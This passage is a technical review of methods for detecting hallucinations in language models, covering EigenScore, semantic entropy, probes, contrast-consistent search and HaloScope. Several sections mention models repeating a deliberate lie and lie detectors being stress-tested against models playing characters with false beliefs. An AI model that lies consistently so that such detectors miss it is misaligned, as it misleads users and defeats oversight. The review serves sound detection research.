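*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) subtracts the average of the answers' vectors from each vector before computing $\Sigma$. With $K = 3$, three identical answers then make every entry of $\Sigma$ zero. All three eigenvalues equal 0.001 once we add the constant, so the score is $\log 0.001 = -6.9$. If the answers differ, at most two eigenvalues can be large, because the three centered vectors sum to zero. If those two are near 1, the score is about $(0 + 0 - 6.9)/3 = -2.3$.

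The published formula in *INSIDE* differs slightly. It subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates from that vector, so identical answers keep one large eigenvalue. For ten identical answers, Chen and colleagues report one eigenvalue of 5.24, nine of 0.001, and a score of −2.63. That score matches the formula only with base-10 logarithms; natural logarithms would give −6.05. A threshold from one implementation therefore can't be used in another without checking how each centers the vectors and which logarithm it uses.

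Identical answers to the same question have identical hidden states, apart from rounding. The number of eigenvalues above 0.001 therefore can't exceed the number of distinct strings, and the two numbers are equal in the examples Chen and colleagues print. Every exact repeat lowers the score by the same large amount, so the score depends heavily on how many distinct strings the model wrote.

Two of these examples show the problem. Asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, LLaMA-7B wrote six different strings, but nine of the ten answers gave the year 1969. Asked who said "I will not go quietly into the night", it also wrote six different strings, but these named five people. The scores were almost the same, −1.59 and −1.61, and both were above the threshold of −1.74 that Chen and colleagues had chosen using labels. The reference answer for the Mass was "from 1967 onwards",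 so flagging 1969 counted as a success, even though the answers varied mostly in wording. Grouping the answers by meaning should easily separate the two cases.

Chen and colleagues justify the score by pointing out that the entropy of a normal distribution is half the log determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. Ten answers are far too few to show whether hidden states with thousands of coordinates follow a normal distribution, so this is better treated as a motivation than as a proof. (EigenScore also correlates with answer length.)

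### Clipping extreme activations

A model can repeat the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues noticed some extreme values in the second-to-last layer and suspected that these make the model overconfident. When LLaMA-7B had many extreme values, it repeatedly named Freddie Mercury, instead of Clare Torry, as the singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky".

To fix this, they clip these values while the model is generating. They keep 3,000 token vectors and use them to find the limits of the top and bottom 0.2% of values for each coordinate. They move any value beyond those limits back to the nearest limit. They hope the model will then vary its answer when it doesn't know the right one.

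Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests. These figures average over all errors, so they don't show whether clipping helped detect errors repeated across sampled answers. Even if all of the improvement came from repeated errors, it would be small.

EigenScore did well in the original tests, which used models of that period. With ten answers per question from LLaMA-7B, it reached 0.804 on CoQA, 0.815 on SQuAD and 0.765 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.748, 0.749 and 0.738 for the average word overlap between answers, which needs no access to the model's internals. On TriviaQA, where most answers are only a word or two, EigenScore reached 0.827, slightly below the 0.836 that Chen and colleagues got from the token probabilities of a single answer.

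### Volumes and kernels outside the model

Several later methods keep the geometric approach but get their vectors from a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. These methods measure the answers' text instead of the activations that produced it, so they work with models whose internals are closed.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models Through Convex Hull Analysis* (2024) reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and sorts them into clusters. It then measures the area of each cluster's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains its points. In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Phillips, Wu and colleagues object that reducing the embeddings to two dimensions discards too much information, and that adding up the areas ignores the distance between clusters. If five of ten answers are identical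 and the other five all give the same contradictory answer, the total area is zero, as it would be if all ten were identical.

Phillips and colleagues measure one shape around all the answers instead. They use archetypal analysis, which finds a few extreme points, called archetypes. Each archetype is a weighted average of the answers' embeddings, and the method chooses them so that weighted averages of the archetypes reproduce every embedding as closely as possible. With $n$ archetypes, the shape they span has volume

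$$V = \frac{1}{(n-1)!}\sqrt{\det(E^\top E)}$$

where the columns of $E$ are the differences between the first archetype and each of the others. For three archetypes, $V$ is the area of a triangle. The score, Geometric Volume, is $\log V$ divided by $n-1$, with a tiny constant added to $V$ so that the logarithm always exists.

Phillips and colleagues prove that a distribution confined to this shape has an entropy of at most $\log V$. Only a uniform distribution reaches that limit, and a few sampled answers may be far from uniform. A single odd answer can therefore make the model look very uncertain. For example, with two archetypes and two distinct answers, a nine-to-one split gives the same volume as a five-to-five split, although their semantic entropies are 0.33 and 0.69.

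They also prove that their limit is tighter than that of Semantic Volume, an earlier method that measures a slanted box instead. For the same edges, the box is larger by a factor of $(n-1)!$. This factor is the same for every question with the same number of archetypes, so by itself it doesn't change how a detector ranks those questions. Any improvement in AUROC would have to come from other differences, such as the use of archetypes.

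A second score, Geometric Suspicion, rates each answer by how unusual it is within its batch, so that users can pick the most typical one. Phillips and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of earlier methods on short questions, and better on medical questions. They describe the spread as a proxy for hallucination risk, not a guarantee that an answer is false.

*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) builds a matrix of similarities between answers, called a kernel, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. This is the matrix entropy formula with answers in place of tokens. The method doesn't require deciding whether two answers have exactly the same meaning, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would probably count as similar instead of unrelated. For two answers with similarity $s$, the scaled eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0 when $s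 = 1$, 0.33 when $s = 0.8$, and 0.69 when $s = 0$.

All these methods depend on the outside model separating answers that differ in ways that matter. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) argues that sentence encoders place texts with shared vocabulary and form close together, whether or not the texts are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both natural replies to a question about Australia's capital, so their embeddings may be close. Marín calls this a working hypothesis and tests it on single answers. If it is right, answers that alternate between the two cities could show very little spread.

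### Predicting the spread from one answer

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that generating extra answers takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. The paper proposes instead a linear probe that predicts semantic entropy from one hidden state.

To train the probe, they have the model answer each question once and store a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers and calculate their semantic entropy. They divide the training questions into high and low entropy, choosing the threshold that leaves the least variation within the two groups, and fit a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Training requires ten extra samples per question but no true-or-false labels. Once trained, the probe needs only a single forward pass, and it can use the last token of the question, before the model has started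 its answer.

Kossen and colleagues tested models from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B. Their probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but were less accurate than sampling ten answers. They may transfer better because entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. However, the probes learn to give a low suspicion score to any answer the model repeats, including a wrong one.

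Newer methods do not need several sampled answers. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) measures the statistical dependence between the hidden states of the question and those of a single answer, and treats weak dependence as a sign of hallucination. On models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, this method took about 51% less computing time than the multi-answer methods, and its AUROC was on average about 3% higher than that of the best multi-answer method.

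In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) average the model's token probabilities over each pair of neighbouring words and take the lowest average in the answer. They don't use hidden states. The table compares this method with ones that sample six extra answers, on two models with 7 billion parameters each.

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama-2 | SQuAD, Llama-2 | CoQA, Llama-2 | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 | SQuAD, Qwen2.5 | CoQA, Qwen2.5 |
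|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.797 | 0.755 | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.802 | 0.755 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 0.621 | 0.618 |
| EigenScore | 0.785 | 0.737 | 0.709 | 0.804 | 0.572 | 0.563 |
| Lowest span confidence | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.822 | 0.673 | 0.730 |

The single-answer score did best in every column except those for Natural Questions, where semantic entropy was slightly better with both models. EigenScore was the weakest of the four throughout. Chen and colleagues reported 0.786 for it on CoQA with Llama-2-7B, but they used ten samples at a temperature of 0.5, while Qiao and colleagues used six at a temperature of 1 and a chat version of the model. These differences may explain part of the drop.

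EigenScore can perform much worse on an unsuitable test. Aiersilan found AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.53 in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. The benchmarks supplied the answers to be judged, but EigenScore samples its own answers from the question alone. If a benchmark pairs one question with a right and a wrong answer, both get essentially the same score, so the AUROC must be close to 0.5. Aiersilan attributes the low AUROCs to this mismatch rather than to a fault in the method.

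Performance also varies a lot between models and datasets. To address this, *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines several sampling-based scores. For each score, the method estimates how often questions the model is known to answer correctly score at least as high as the new question. If only one of 99 such questions does, the estimate is $(1+1)/(1+99) = 0.02$. The method flags a possible hallucination if any of these estimates is low enough, after adjusting for the number of scores. The results were steadier across models, but the method used 20 answers per question and needs reference answers to build the set of correctly answered questions.

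### Errors that repeat

None of these methods can detect an error through spread if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the Detroit Red Wings" in every sample, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −2.63, the same as when the model repeatedly and correctly answered that the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were the electors.

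Identical answers produce identical hidden states, so measuring the differences between those states can't show that the answer is false. The states themselves might still contain evidence that it is.

The same applies to a deliberate lie that the model repeats, like the one in Wu and colleagues' microprocessor example. A lie that changed between samples would create spread, but it would then look like a guess. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy cannot detect lies or learned misconceptions. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

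In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Across Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, they found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately. The table shows AUROCs averaged over two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

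| Detector | Trained on labels? | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | No | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | No | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, tested on the same dataset | Yes | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, tested on the other dataset | Yes | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors largely by definition. If every error has zero entropy, an error can at best tie with a correct answer, and if 90% of correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45. The result still matters because these errors are common. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.80 if a fifth of all errors were self-consistent, but only 0.67 if half were. So sampling-based detectors will probably get worse as models improve and make fewer inconsistent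 errors. Training that rewards low entropy could have the same effect if it makes wrong answers more consistent.

The probes also did worse on repeated errors, but their AUROC of 0.81 was still well above chance. The hidden states of one answer therefore contain some information about these errors that the spread between answers does not. Cheang and colleagues' probes did worse than this on associated errors, perhaps partly because Tan and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on validation data. The two kinds of error also overlap only partly, because a model could repeat an answer without relying on a strong association.

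A second model can also help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through another model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with the original probe's. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, but both probes still needed labels.

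## Truth directions found from contrasting answers

Researchers can look for errors that a model repeats in every sample by running both possible answers to a yes-or-no question through the model. One of the two answers must be true, so a consistent difference between the hidden states they produce might show which one it is without labels.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It only works for questions with two opposite answers. (Ordinary answers without an opposite need methods that sort hidden states into groups.)

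### How the search works

The method turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the hidden state of the last token in each text, $h_i^+$ for "yes" and $h_i^-$ for "no".

The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" state $\mu^+$ from every "yes" state, and the average "no" state $\mu^-$ from every "no" state:

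$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

Suppose the word "Yes" adds 5 to one coordinate, while a true statement adds 1 to a second coordinate and a false one subtracts 1. The "yes" states average 5 on the first coordinate, so subtracting their average removes the effect of the word. If half of the "yes" answers are true, the states average 0 on the second coordinate, and the difference between true and false remains. But if "yes" were the right answer to every question, the subtraction would remove that difference too.

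A linear probe then turns each normalised state into a probability that the text is true, $p = \sigma(w^\top \tilde h + b)$. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \left(p^+ + p^- - 1\right)^2 + \min\left(p^+, p^-\right)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is low.

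| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a new question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and says "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first and last rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. Reversing the signs of $w$ and $b$ turns every 0.9 into 0.1 without changing the loss, so even a perfect search finds two groups of statements without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test set and kept the more accurate one, so no probe could score below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than "A" alone.

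### The top principal component

Burns and colleagues also describe a simpler method. The two texts in a pair are almost identical, so subtracting one state from the other cancels most of what they share. The method takes the differences $\delta_i = \tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-$ and finds the direction along which they vary most, which is their top principal component:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} \sum_i \left(w^\top \delta_i\right)^2$$

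It answers each question according to the sign of $w^{*\top}\delta_i$, and it has the same problem of not knowing which sign means "true".

The formula doesn't mention probability or logic, but it has much in common with the CCS loss, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show. If $x$ and $y$ are the positions of the "yes" and "no" states along some direction, both averaging zero, then

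$$\mathrm{Var}(x - y) = E(x^2) + E(y^2) - 2E(xy)$$

The first two terms are large when the positions $x$ and $y$ are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when they have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reasoning and reading comprehension. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

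| Method | Uses labels? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | No | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that half are "yes" | No | 67.2% |
| Top principal component | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted answers. But on GPT-J, the only model tested that generates text the way most current chatbots do, CCS reached only 61.7% accuracy, while logistic regression reached 78.1%.

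Burns and colleagues got their most encouraging result when they tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. Most models weren't affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model's activations contained correct answers that it didn't give. However, a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual format. Burns and colleagues didn't test CCS on deception because they knew of no suitable test.

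### Any two-way feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in the way CCS requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature. (Farquhar later led the work on semantic entropy.)

To prove this, let $h$ be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two outputs always add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is $h$.

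Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general result. The original confidence term is low for outputs near 0 but not for outputs near 1, so they first replace it with a symmetric one, $\min(p^+, p^-, 1-p^+, 1-p^-)^2$. Replacing $p$ with $1 - p$ for both outputs in a pair then leaves the loss unchanged. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and both have a loss of 0.02. By choosing which pairs to reverse, one can make any probe give any set of answers without changing its loss.

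These proofs don't show that a linear probe can produce every set of answers, or that training would find the wrong one. The feature the search finds depends on how the model represents the texts, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which features it finds in practice.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Without these words, the label-free methods classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of random guessing. The top principal component and a simple clustering method instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with high accuracy. CCS results varied with the probe's random starting values, and many of the 50 runs separated the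 two groups of prompts perfectly.

Laurito and colleagues explain that a method based on differences can find the added word, even though the word is the same in both halves of a pair, because a model can also represent combinations of features. Suppose a direction in the hidden states has the value 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. This value changes between the two halves of every pair, so it satisfies the loss, but it contains no information about the review.

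Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect became clear only when the prompt stated Alice's opinion about five times.

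In a subtler version, the task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt never stated Alice's view of that text. Worked examples showed that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL did not show this effect.

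Farquhar and colleagues mention that, for the film reviews, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer. This is a simpler explanation than the probe having found Alice's beliefs.

They also found that wording alone could change the results. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to take each question literally and avoid common myths made the label-free methods more accurate. They argue the instruction shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge. But it might if it makes the model check the statement more carefully, since Burns and colleagues say CCS requires a model to be actively evaluating whether its input is true.

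### Why prominent features win

CCS and the top principal component agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Schouten and Bloem (2025) help explain why in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, where they trained probes for Llama-2-7B with only one of the two terms in the CCS loss. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with the confidence term alone had average accuracies of 81 to 100%, while those trained with the consistency term alone, which was supposed to capture the logic of truth, reached only 60 to 70%.

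A probe can satisfy the consistency term with a direction along which the hidden states barely vary, because all its probabilities are then close to 0.5. The confidence term rules this out by favouring directions along which they vary a lot. This helps the probe find truth if truth is prominent in the hidden states, but steers it towards another feature if that feature is more prominent.

Schouten and Bloem instead look for the unit vector $w$ that makes this sum as negative as possible:

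$$\sum_i \left(w^\top \tilde h_i^+\right)\left(w^\top \tilde h_i^-\right)$$

Each product is negative when the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero. A standard eigenvalue calculation solves the problem exactly, so the result doesn't depend on random starting values. This method was nearly as accurate as CCS on datasets where CCS was stable. It also ranks other directions by how strongly they separate the pairs. If several directions have similar eigenvalues, the pairs probably differ in more than one way.

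This happened on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, where the top direction was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem looked at the answers with the most extreme scores and found that the direction separated bad events ("His guests went hungry") from good ones ("His guests were gracious"). The next direction was 70% accurate. The eigenvalues were a useful warning that didn't require labels, but confirming that the next direction was better did. Even one dominant eigenvalue wouldn't prove that the feature is truth, since Alice's opinion could presumably produce one too.

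### Clustering before normalising

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before fitting a probe. Their method, Cluster-Norm, has three steps:

1. It averages the two hidden states in each pair, which should cancel any difference between the true and false halves and keep what they share, such as the word "Banana".
2. It groups these averages with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
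3. It normalises the "yes" and "no" states separately within each cluster, instead of across the whole dataset.

In the banana experiment, the misleading combination has the value 1 for every "positive" half in the "Banana" cluster, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. Truth remains because some of those halves are true and others are false.

The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B. The last three rows use CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions, with different instructions in the prompt.

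| Test | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | Top component | Top component with Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Claims, "interpret literally" | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Claims, answered by a professor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

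Cluster-Norm greatly reduced the damage from random words. It also helped CCS when the prompt stated Alice's opinion, but it barely changed the top component. It didn't reduce sensitivity to the prompt, and Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Logistic regression did about equally well with all three prompts, so the hidden states contained the information each time.

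Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result of the experiment with Alice's dislike of companies on any of the three models they tried, where ordinary CCS was already accurate. They also found that Alice's stated opinion was generally less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, so the size of these effects depends on the model.

### Coherent beliefs about something other than truth

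Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that CCS can fail even without added distractions. They trained CCS probes for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, using simple facts and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs they tabulate, which is very low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, it gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04.

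Normalisation is meant to prevent this, and with a linear probe it largely would, because it gives both groups the same average score before the sigmoid. The probe in these results had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which can separate two groups even when their averages are equal. Levinstein and Herrmann say that other versions did no better. But Schouten and Bloem's linear probes reached at least 91% on three sets of simple facts, so I hesitate to treat this experiment as typical of CCS.

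Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that no amount of logical consistency can distinguish truth from other properties. For example, the probabilities that a statement is and isn't "true and commonly believed" must add up to one, just as they do for truth. A probe that tracked this property would satisfy the CCS loss perfectly while rejecting every little-known fact. A probe that tracked "believed by most people" would also satisfy the loss. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some of these alternatives, but far from all.

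They also point out that a CCS probability isn't the model's degree of belief. The loss is 0.16 for the pair (0.6, 0.4) but only 0.0001 for (0.99, 0.01), so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure. At best, the probe shows which answer the model favours.

### Harder tests

Most early tests used datasets with equal numbers of true and false examples and no obvious distractions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages and tested CCS, the top principal component and several other methods, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

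They first added distractions to a task where the model had to choose the better of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top component when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

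Some datasets already contain a distraction. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could sort political statements by factual correctness. Almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead, except those that combined many principal components.

Unbalanced training data also caused problems. In one test, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. Only a probe trained on labelled examples from an easier task exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. On maths solutions, CCS did much worse when all the training examples were correct, as expected given the normalisation step. Oddly, it did as well as usual or better when they were all wrong.

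Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give the opinions scores near the middle. None of the label-free methods did this reliably, and their scores for opinions were often about as extreme as their scores for maths.

The researchers used labels to choose the layer and the sign of the probes, which gave the probes an advantage. Somebody using CCS on questions that humans can't answer would have no labels for either choice.

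The same problem affects methods that don't use hidden states. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that a model finds mutually predictable. In a test designed to be impossible, Llama 70B had to judge which of two poems was better, when the hidden rule was to prefer poems containing the word "sun". The method did no better than guessing, because nothing made that rule prominent to the model.

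*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends CCS to measure how robust a model's stored knowledge is. CCS also remains useful for exploring which features distinguish two sets of texts. But using it to detect false answers requires labelled examples to confirm that it has found truth, and anyone who has those could train a supervised probe instead.

### A model's knowledge or a character's

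Better normalisation might remove the effect of words like "Banana", but simulated characters are a harder problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model trained on internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns had suggested in 2022 that there might be only a few such sets, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the number is small.

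von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this problem directly, although they didn't include CCS. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth. They defined a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant, and kept only questions where that answer was correct. This definition makes the test possible, but it doesn't settle the philosophical question, since the assistant is arguably a character too.

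A detector could do well just by recognising the prompt that sets up the character. To prevent this, the researchers also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. The table gives AUROC for five of the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B.

| How the researchers found the direction | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component of honest versus untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 |
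| "Yes" versus "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| Labelled answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Labelled facts | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Labelled facts, plus prompts demanding false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 |

One problem was that many detectors failed to separate truth from obedience to instructions. In one test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Von Klinski and colleagues ran versions of eight earlier detectors on this test, and seven usually ranked the wrong answer above the correct one. The eighth did not, but it usually ranked wrong answers higher in two of the other four tests.

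The last detector in the table avoids this confusion because its training data include questions with instructions to answer falsely, along with labels showing which answer is true. CCS couldn't learn to distinguish truth from obedience using unlabelled versions of those questions. Whether an answer follows the instruction changes between the two halves of each pair just as truth does, so it satisfies the loss equally well.

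Some failures remain unexplained even with the labelled approach. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" detector passed the obedience test almost perfectly, along with tests for two other known confusions, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

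## Sorting unlabelled answers into groups

For answers with no natural opposite, such as a name or a paragraph, researchers can collect many of a model's own outputs, some true and some false, and look for two groups among their hidden states. A chatbot already produces such outputs in normal use. But answers also differ in topic, length and style, and any of these may separate the hidden states more than truth does.

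### HaloScope

Du and colleagues treat the pile as a mixture in which an unknown share $\pi$ of the answers is false. Their method, HaloScope, works as follows:

1. It runs each question and its answer through the model, takes the last token's hidden state at one layer, and subtracts the average over the whole pile. This gives a centred vector $f_i$ for each answer.
2. It uses singular value decomposition to find the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of these vectors.
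3. It scores each answer by its squared distance from the centre along the top $k$ directions, giving more weight to directions with larger singular values $\sigma_j$:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,(f_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

4. It provisionally labels answers above a threshold as false and the rest as true.
5. It trains a small neural network on these provisional labels and uses the network to judge new answers.

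Squaring the distances gives both ends of a direction the same score, so the method works without specifying which end is "true". However, it assumes that false answers lie farther from the centre than true ones.

Some of the provisional labels are wrong, but the trained network still did better than the raw score on all four datasets that Du and colleagues tested with LLaMA-2-7b-chat. This is plausible, since a classifier can average out random labelling mistakes. The network's AUROC was 0.786 on TruthfulQA, 0.774 on TriviaQA, 0.764 on CoQA and 0.940 on TydiQA. HaloScope beat the best competing method by a wide margin on TruthfulQA and TydiQA, but by less than 0.02 on the other two.

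A classifier trained on the correct labels scored 0.810 on TruthfulQA, so HaloScope seemed to lose little by not using them. However, the test had only about 200 questions, and HaloScope's score was not very stable. A different random split gave 0.764. Using 400 unlabelled answers instead of 512 gave 0.730, slightly less than the 0.733 from using 100.

### What the pile has to look like

Du and colleagues expect false answers to lie far from the centre because most answers are true. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the answers are false, and the averages of the true and false answers are a distance of 1 apart. The centre of all the answers is then $\pi$ from the true average and $1-\pi$ from the false one, so it is closer to the larger group. The difference between the groups adds $\pi(1-\pi)$ to the overall variance.

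| Share of false answers | Squared distance of false average from centre | Squared distance of true average from centre | Variance due to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 71% | 0.084 | 0.504 | 0.206 |

When few answers are false, the false ones are far from the centre but contribute almost nothing to the variance, so some other difference will probably determine the top directions. When half are false, the averages of the true and false answers are equally far from the centre, and the score can't separate them. When more than half are false, the average of the true answers is farther from the centre, so the score is backwards. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-3-8B got 71% of its answers about people wrong. If truth determined the top direction for those answers, HaloScope would tend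 to flag the correct ones.

False answers could also be farther out because they are more scattered, whatever share of the answers they make up. *The Confidence Manifold* suggests that this effect is small, at least for ready-made answers. On Qwen2-7B, a classifier that allowed the true and false groups to have different spreads scored 0.921, and one that assumed equal spreads scored 0.913.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the directions carry over between datasets. When they used directions from TriviaQA answers to label TruthfulQA answers, the AUROC fell only from 0.786 to 0.763. But they then trained the classifier on the TruthfulQA answers, so they did not test a finished detector on unfamiliar data. They acknowledge that the method still performs worse when the unlabelled answers differ drastically from the test questions.

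### Starting from a few labelled answers

In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's hidden states for true and false answers often don't form separate groups, because training rewards the model for predicting text rather than for telling true from false. They therefore rearrange the hidden states before looking for groups.

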